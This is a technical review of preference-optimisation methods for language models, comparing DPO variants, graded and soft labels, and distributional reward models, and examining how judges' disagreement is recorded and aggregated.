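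All the language-model tests used greedy decoding, so they can't show how much of the gap it caused. But greedy decoding is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because conservative DPO performed about as well as DPO under the same decoding on the original Anthropic and Reddit pairs. Against PaLM 2-L, conservative DPO won 23.1% of comparisons on summaries, compared with 22.9% for DPO, and both won 66.5% on harmlessness. When the researchers trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together, conservative DPO beat DPO by one to two points.

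Conservative DPO did badly mainly on datasets full of moderate labels, which have small target margins. This suggests that the trained model stayed too close to the reference model. Lowering beta would move it further away, but the researchers kept beta at 0.1, the value they used for DPO. On Plasma Plan, they tried several values for DPO, which did best at 0.1, and for geometric DPO, which did best at 0.3, but not for conservative DPO. The most informative missing run would be conservative DPO with a lower beta.

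Length may also have affected the win rates, which aren't adjusted for it. In the paper's two sample tasks, the plans from DPO had six and eight steps, those from conservative DPO three and six, and those from geometric DPO seven and eleven. The judge's instructions called for complete and informative plans. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but a preference for longer plans would produce the same ranking.

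### Prices against plain choices

Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments with CDPO, their loss for training on prices. The first used two models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers chose the better response to each prompt, priced the improvement, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training adjusted only the mix of the two models. CDPO gave more weight to the labeller's preferred model in 90% of 401 trials, and DPO did so in 83%.

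This experiment isolates the effect of the labels, although the paper doesn't make the point. Let θ be the share of the first model in the mixture, and suppose each model always gives the same response to a prompt. The reward margin between the first model's response and the second's is then the same on all three prompts:

m = β log( θ / (1 − θ) )

DPO therefore favours whichever model won more prompts. CDPO's squared loss is lowest when m equals the average price, counting prices as negative where the second model did better. If every price were 1, the squared loss would also favour the model that won more prompts, so CDPO's advantage must come from the prices rather than the change of loss.

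The methods disagreed in 48 trials. CDPO was right in 44 of them and DPO in 16. These counts total more than 48 because either choice counts as correct when the labeller has no preference between the models, which must have happened 12 times. In the other 36 disagreements, CDPO was right 32 times.

The result is good evidence that prices help predict which model the same person prefers, but weaker evidence about how much they would help elsewhere. The labellers had already priced the three improvements and may have just added up their own numbers. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

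For the second experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on preferences simulated by a reward model, which scored both responses in each UltraFeedback pair. CDPO learned from the difference in scores, while DPO learned only which score was higher. The same reward model then scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts. CDPO's average gain in reward over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000.

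Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal data would be worth having even if a developer could collect only a tenth as much. But the labels in their experiment were free of human error and came from the same model that judged the results. Changing the loss can also change how quickly a model learns at a given learning rate. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of perfect intensity labels and a squared loss.

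The third experiment repeated the training with the labellers' real choices and prices. Most rows of the table show how often each model favoured the better response in held-out pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style. The last row is the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
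|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by Claude's importance ratings | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO was no better at picking winners overall, but it did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style, which fits the theory. However, both models were close to chance on the unweighted measure. The two style figures exactly match 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9, so that group may be tiny. Sampling error on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts is about one point for each score. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by less than half a point.

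The results also depend heavily on beta. At a beta of 0.25, both models favoured the better response only 34% of the time, much worse than guessing. At 0.01, CDPO reached 65% and DPO 50%. CDPO led on the price-weighted measure at all three settings, but its 15-point lead in plain accuracy at the lowest beta is hard to attribute to the prices alone, since both methods learned from the same winners.

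### Separating the label from the loss

In the second and third experiments, CDPO differs from DPO in both its labels and its loss. Whitfill and Slocum did not train a model with hard labels and a squared loss, which would have separated the effects of the two changes. IPO with a suitable target margin would provide this comparison. A complete design would have four runs, one for each combination of label type and loss.

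Other experiments show that the loss alone can matter this much. *BPO* (2025) reports that, with hard labels, replacing DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss raised the score on benchmarks that include competition mathematics from 41.0% to 43.1%, a gain as large as CDPO's on Arena-Hard. In the PaLM experiments, switching from DPO to IPO with the same hard labels raised the win rate on helpfulness from 16% to 22% but cut it on Plasma Plan from 66% to 31%. The researchers also raised beta from 0.1 to 1 on helpfulness, so that gain reflects both changes, but they kept it at 0.1 on Plasma Plan.

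The price-weighted gain is harder to attribute to the loss, because a squared loss with the same target for every pair contains no information about which pairs are expensive. That gain is therefore better evidence than the Arena-Hard score that the prices helped.

Experiments with soft labels need a similar control, a run that gives every winner the same soft label. Uniform labels add no information about individual pairs, but they can still help by preventing extreme margins. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes DPO training of a small Qwen3 model on labels inferred from a model's internal activations. Stronger uniform smoothing raised the trained model's win-or-tie rate from 37% to 67% against a model trained on the original labels. Without a uniform-label run, an experimenter could easily mistake this benefit for the value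 of knowing how judges voted.

Classification research has included that control. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), models trained on annotators' votes predicted which items were contested much better than models trained with uniform smoothing. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the spread of 100 annotators' answers, compared with 0.45 to 0.49 across five levels of smoothing. Accuracy was nearly the same as with hard labels, at 77.8% against 76.9%. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) also reports a better match to annotators' disagreement, with equal accuracy on one image dataset and higher accuracy on one language dataset. The Plasma Plan results show that predicting how people's answers divide is a different skill from writing responses they prefer.

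Diverse Preference Learning (*DPL*; Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) changes even more at once. It uses GPT-4's scores to sort UltraFeedback pairs into categories, which set the weights of the three parts of its loss. One part trains the model to imitate the winner, one compares the two responses, and one makes the loser less probable. All three apply if one response is good and the other bad. If both are good, the model only imitates the winner, and if both are bad, it only learns to avoid the loser.

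They trained Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, and had GPT-4o rate six models' responses to each prompt. The better of their two versions ranked first 21.3% of the time. The best existing method, KTO, which learns from good and bad examples, ranked first 17.1% of the time. No run used all three parts of the loss with the same weights for every pair, so the gain could come from the extra parts instead of the scores.

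Nath and colleagues tested the value of equally rated pairs and found that leaving them out lowered the better version's win rates by about 1.5 points on average. But the loss trains the model to imitate one response if both are good and to suppress one if both are bad, never to treat the two as equal. The experiment therefore shows the value of more examples, much as Pang and colleagues found for the winners of close pairs.

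*Beyond Binary Preferences: Graded Preference Optimization for Limb-Motion Captioning* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using models that describe how people move. The researchers added a weight and a margin to the DPO loss, both based on how severe an error is, and switched each on and off.

| Score for reporting actions correctly | Neither | Weight only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
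| Qwen2.5 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 13.2 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 23.1 |

A third model, LLaVA-2, also did best with both. These are the clearest gains from grades among the 2026 results. But a constant margin would have been a useful control, since Guo and colleagues found that a fixed offset improves DPO even without ties. Errors in a motion caption are also easier to grade consistently than flaws in an open-ended answer.

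### Newer models and null results

Results for general-purpose assistants are less encouraging. In the tests by Khorasani and colleagues described earlier, margins set by human grades brought no clear gain over ordinary DPO in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. At eight billion parameters the gain was small, with an average difference in reward of 0.32 and a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.82. The offset method of Amini and colleagues won 52.8% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, which is compatible with no gain.

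They also tested MMPO, which turns grades into soft labels and uses them as targets. With the larger model, MMPO won only 45.8% of comparisons with DPO (95% interval, 42.4% to 49.2%). This is similar to the poor results of conservative DPO, but with human grades and a newer model. Here too, a different beta might have helped, since the researchers did not exhaustively retune the existing methods.

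How the loss handled length seems to have mattered more than grades. SimPO, which ignores grades and divides each response's log-probability by its length, had a 58.9% win rate against DPO. A method that combined length normalisation with graded margins had a 56.6% win rate. Adding a learned scale for each prompt raised this to 65.3%, the best result. That scale also depends on the grades, so it is unclear how much the scale and the grades each contributed.

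In experiments run in 2024, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues repeatedly sampled responses, had a model rate them, and trained only on pairs whose ratings differed by a minimum amount (*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, 2026). Varying that minimum from 1 to 5 changed the win rate by at most 2.4 points. *ADPO* (2025) reports that, in simulations with artificial noise, hard labels won in 7 of 12 settings and soft labels in 5. Hard labels did better mainly when the noise was heavy.

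Many of these differences are small enough to be chance. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same DPO recipe on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, averaged 54.9% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Two runs of one method would therefore typically differ by about 4 points, and detecting a true gain of 3 points would take about seven runs of each method. The PaLM study used one run per setting, as did Khorasani and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues. The PaLM study's significance test across prompts does not account for variation between runs. The consistency of that study's results across datasets is more persuasive than any single gap.

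The main comparisons also differ in their models, labels and judges:

| Method | Models | Source of grades | Judge or metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric DPO | PaLM 2-XS, Gemma 2B and 7B | PaLM 2-L probabilities | PaLM 2-L win rate | Ahead of DPO by 0.7 to 6.2 points against GPT-4 |
| CDPO, real labels | Mistral 7B | Five people's prices | Held-out choices, Arena-Hard | Level unweighted, 3.9 points ahead weighted by price |
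| Diverse Preference Learning | Phi-3-Mini | GPT-4 scores | GPT-4o first places | 4.2 points ahead of KTO |
| DPO with fixed margins | Llama 1B and 8B | Human grades | Skywork reward model | 50.6% and 54.8% against DPO |

The largest model of known size in the table has eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. The largest gains came from grades supplied by a language model, and Viano and colleagues also found gains with GPT-4's ratings. A language model may grade more consistently than people, but it may also share the judge's preferences.

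The PaLM study is the most exposed to this problem, because PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, helped choose which checkpoint to keep, and judged the final responses. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on their own data, by an average of about 24% on one measure. All the methods in the PaLM study learned from the same judge, so much of that advantage should cancel out, but a soft label carries more information about the judge's preferences than a hard one. PaLM 2-L agreed with human judges on 81% of a sample of 861 pairs of plans.

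### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate counts every win equally, as a hard label does, so it can fail to reflect the gain that intensity labels are meant to produce. Suppose a model trained on prices beats an ordinary DPO model on 45 of 100 prompts and loses on the other 55. If five of its wins correct dangerous errors worth 20 each, and every other win or loss is worth 1, it leads by 140 to 55 in total value despite its 45% win rate.

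Whitfill and Slocum's third experiment shows a milder version of this. The methods are equally accurate when every pair counts equally, but CDPO leads when pairs are weighted. However, the result can depend on the weights. Weighting by price tests CDPO on the quantity it learned from. Claude's ratings are a more independent source of weights, though they reflect a language model's judgment of what matters.

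The PaLM researchers also averaged PaLM 2-L's probability that each response was better, instead of counting every probability above one half as a win. On Plasma Plan, this shrank geometric DPO's lead over DPO against GPT-4 from 6.2 points to 1.6, and DPO's lead over conservative DPO from 31 points to 9, so many of the wins were narrow. But the averages still don't show how much better a response is, because they measure the judge's confidence, and a judge can be as sure that a typo makes a response worse as that a dangerous dose does.

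Average reward is a better measure than win rate if the reward scale reflects value. But a reward model fitted to hard labels infers its scale from how often responses win, so its averages may not reflect how much better one response is than another. Accuracy on standard preference benchmarks, like win rate, ignores the size of the difference. Even calibration tests can favour hard labels. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* reports that models trained on hard labels looked better calibrated when the test used majority votes, because it penalised models that correctly gave less confident predictions on contested items.

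A better test would have new labellers rate the size of the differences between two trained models' responses to a random sample of prompts. The sample would need to be fairly large because serious errors are rare. If graded training prevents an error rated at 20 on one prompt in 100 and changes nothing else, the average gain is 0.2 per prompt, and it takes about 400 prompts for that gain to reach twice its standard error.

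## Whether an even split means indifference or disagreement

In pair C, five judges chose each response. All ten may have seen no difference and picked at random, or five may have strongly preferred one response and five the other. A single reward per response can't distinguish these cases, because the reward margin is zero in both. A soft label can't either, because it is 0.5 in both. Averaging the judges' intensities doesn't help, since ten judgements of zero have the same average as five of +3 and five of −3.

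If the judges were indifferent, either response will do for users, but if the judges were divided, about half of users will get the answer they like less, whichever one the model writes.

### What each kind of record preserves

An even split can also arise because every judge wavers, preferring one response today and the other tomorrow. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) identifies which judgements a developer would need to tell these causes apart. The table shows the extreme case of each cause, assuming that judges who see no difference pick at random when they have to choose.

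| Cause of a 5–5 split | Two different judges disagree | One judge, asked twice, changes answer | Judges call a tie if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge sees a difference | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Every judge wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each response | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Winner-and-loser labels from unidentified judges show only how often different judges disagree. That rate is the same in every row, so collecting more labels cannot identify the cause of an even split. Asking the same judge again shows whether the disagreement is lasting, and offering a tie option shows whether judges are indifferent, but separating all three causes requires both.

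Uneven votes are ambiguous too. A 6–4 split could mean that 20% of judges prefer the first response and the other 80% see no difference and split their votes evenly. Under the same assumption about indifferent judges, at most 20% can be indifferent in a 9–1 split.

The extreme cases are easy to tell apart. If ten judges split evenly on a pair and all repeat their answers when asked again, they are unlikely to be tossing coins, since that would happen by chance once in 1,024 tries. But they may remember what they said. Real people also fall between the extremes. In the study of AI memory described earlier, ten participants reversed 24 of their 75 choices after three days.

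Repeated judgements are also hard to collect. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. But a judge may not have to see the same pair twice. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that knowing the same person made two judgements is enough, even if the judgements were on different pairs. A model can learn from these linked judgements how people's answers are related, and so estimate how much their preferences vary. Storing an anonymous number for each judge would preserve the links with almost no extra effort.

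| Record | Choice probability | How much better | Ties | Lasting disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label, one random judge | only by pooling many pairs | no | no | no |
| Hard label, majority vote | no | no | no | no |
| Soft label | yes | no | no | no |
| Counts of wins, losses and ties | yes | no | yes | no |
| Average intensity | no | yes, on average | no | no |
| Every judgement, linked to its judge | yes | if judges grade | if judges can call ties | yes, with enough judgements per judge |

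### Acceptable responses that lose

A comparison also doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked about each response separately in *Hidden Consensus*. They used 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, each with three model-written responses. For each prompt, three of the 20 Malaysian participants marked every response as acceptable or not.

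On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support. One prompt concerned the use of Malay, the national language, in a private company. All three judges accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business communication. A developer who keeps one winner per prompt would label the second answer a loser, and a hard label implies that the ideal model would never write it.

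The 79% figure mainly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and doesn't show that they converged on particular ones. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If every rating were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support.

The study is also small, with only three judges per prompt, and it trained no model, so it can't show what a trained model would lose. A judge who accepts two answers may still clearly prefer one. The results support asking judges about acceptability as well as preference, but not recording every pair of accepted responses as a tie.

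### How one reward combines divided judges

When judges disagree about several responses, a single reward for each has to combine their views. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the Bradley-Terry model does this much like the Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda score is its probability of beating an alternative drawn at random from the responses in the comparison data. With unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any reward, training ranks the responses to a prompt by their Borda scores.

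The proof is short. Training adjusts the reward of each response y until its average predicted win rate matches its actual one:

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over alternatives z = Borda score of y

The left side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda score means a higher reward. The result is only approximate for real models, because they are trained on few of the possible comparisons and can't set each reward independently.

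Shirali and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three equally common kinds of reader, who value summaries of different lengths as follows:

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If readers always choose the summary they value more, the medium summary beats each of the others two-thirds of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives it a reward 0.69 higher than theirs, although it has the lowest average value. If readers instead make errors in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the medium summary still ranks first, but it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons.

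A Borda score thus reflects how widely a response is preferred, but not how strongly or by whom. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much more harm to the low-income minority. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer may also reasonably want the answer that the most people find acceptable.

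Borda scores also depend on which alternatives the developer samples. Shirali and colleagues estimated the values behind answers to 1,519 survey questions and found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, the Copeland rule replaces the Borda count, and responses are ranked by how many majority contests they win.

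Researchers can recover the average reward difference if their records identify each judge's type. Suppose there are two equally common types, with reward differences of 3 and −1 between two responses. The average difference is 1, but the first response wins only 61% of the pooled votes, which implies a difference of 0.45. If one judge of each type votes on every pair, the odds that both choose the first response, rather than both choosing the second, are e^(3 − 1), or about 7.4. Half the logarithm of those odds is 1, the correct average.

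Shirali and colleagues turn this into a version of DPO that trains only on unanimous pairs. They prove that with more than three types of judge, any loss of this general kind that finds the best model must ignore the pairs on which the types disagree. When they simulated users who wanted long, short or medium-length text, the trained model's ranking matched the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. This improvement required much more data, because every type had to judge every pair.

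### Reward models with a spread

Instead of a single reward, a model can learn a range of rewards for each response. In the simplest version of distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. The spread s represents variation that the response itself doesn't explain, such as differences between judges. Two responses with equal means each win half the time, whether their spreads are small, which can represent indifference, or large, which can represent disagreement.

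Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's data, in which some judges chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. When they trained a model on each kind of judgement separately, the responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in reward. When they combined the data without labelling the two kinds, the share fell to 53%, so the conflict showed in the model's output.

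They then checked how often reward models preferred a harmful response to a prompt designed to elicit one. An ordinary model trained on the combined data did so 25% of the time. A model that assigned a probability to each of a fixed set of scores did so 32% of the time when it ranked responses by their mean score, but only 13% when it ranked them by their lowest plausible score, which penalises contested responses.

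But a model that can represent disagreement may still be unable to learn it from comparisons. If two responses have equal means, the model predicts an even split whatever their spreads are. Comparisons with other responses narrow the possibilities, but Fang and colleagues prove that they can never determine the overall scale. For example, the model predicts a 76% win rate when the means are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, and the same rate when the means are 2 apart and both spreads are 2.

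Fang and colleagues solve this with anchors, two extra labels that record whether a response clears a low and a high threshold of quality. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response clears the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 16% of the time, its quality must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

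In Fang and colleagues' experiments, a reward model or a DeepSeek language model supplied the anchors by scoring each response. Those scores fix the scale, but one score from an AI judge doesn't show how people divide. The preference data also omit even splits, the case that matters most here, because the researchers counted each tie as half a vote for each side and then discarded every evenly split pair.

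They trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, with anchors from a Skywork reward model. PersonalLLM's votes come from ten reward models, not from people.

| Training data and model size | Soft labels from individual votes | Majority labels | Spread, no anchors | Spread with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
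| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 73.2% | 82.1% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 82.9% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% |

Soft labels beat majority labels in five of the eight rows. They also gave more accurate probabilities in six, which fits the earlier finding that training on majority votes makes a model overconfident. Learning a spread without anchors did not consistently improve on soft labels alone.

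Anchors helped in nearly every row, but probably not only by making the spread meaningful. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, so its labels also transfer information about quality from a stronger model. Training an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the same anchor scores would show how much of the gain comes from the spread.

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't describe the scores of a response that half of judges love and half hate. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, remove that restriction by using diffusion, a technique from image generation. A frozen language model first converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network then uses those numbers to turn random noise into a reward, removing some of the noise in each of ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 rewards, which can form several clusters.

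They trained one version on 569,000 examples rated on up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. It averaged 66.2 on standard tests of reward models, compared with 62.3 for a model with the same training data and underlying language model but a single score per response.

They used repeated ratings from HelpSteer2 to test whether the clusters reflected human disagreement. The clusters tracked it only loosely. The model produced separate clusters for 63.2% of responses that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point on a five-point scale.

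A second version learned from 273,000 winner-and-loser pairs, where an even split could again mean either indifference or disagreement. The pairs have no ratings, so the researchers gave every winner a made-up reward of +½ and every loser −½. If similar responses win half of their comparisons, the model may learn two clusters of rewards even if every judge was indifferent and chose at random. Wang and colleagues compared only the ratings-trained version against human disagreement.

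### From the reward to the answer

A reward model may represent disagreement well while the language model trained on it shows none. Reinforcement learning usually maximises one number per response, so the developer has to reduce the reward model's distribution of scores to a mean or a cautious lower estimate before training.

An even split produces a zero margin, which preserves the reference model's ratio between the two responses, so the resulting mix may be uneven. If the model always writes its most probable response, it behaves just as if the judges had unanimously preferred that response.

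If half of users want one response, half want the other, and the model can't tell which users want which, half will get the one they want whether the model always writes the first, always writes the second or alternates. Knowing that people disagree helps only if the model can ask what the user wants, adapt to what it knows about them or find a third response that both groups like. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for adapting to each user within fixed safety limits, but acknowledges that this could trap people in filter bubbles or make them easier to manipulate.

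Some disagreement is error. If judges split evenly on the right dose of a drug, the model should give the correct dose, not try to satisfy both sides. Asking the judges again would filter out careless clicks, but not false beliefs or a consistent misreading of the instructions. Saravanan and colleagues accept that their measure of lasting disagreement can't distinguish such mistakes from differences in values. Records of each judge's choices can show a developer where people firmly disagree, but someone still has to decide whether either side is wrong.

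Many systems will also have to give everyone the same answer, either because they know nothing about the user or because a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Shirali and colleagues defend training a single model in such cases, but they regard it as a tool for making decisions and warn against treating its answers as evidence of what a population wants.
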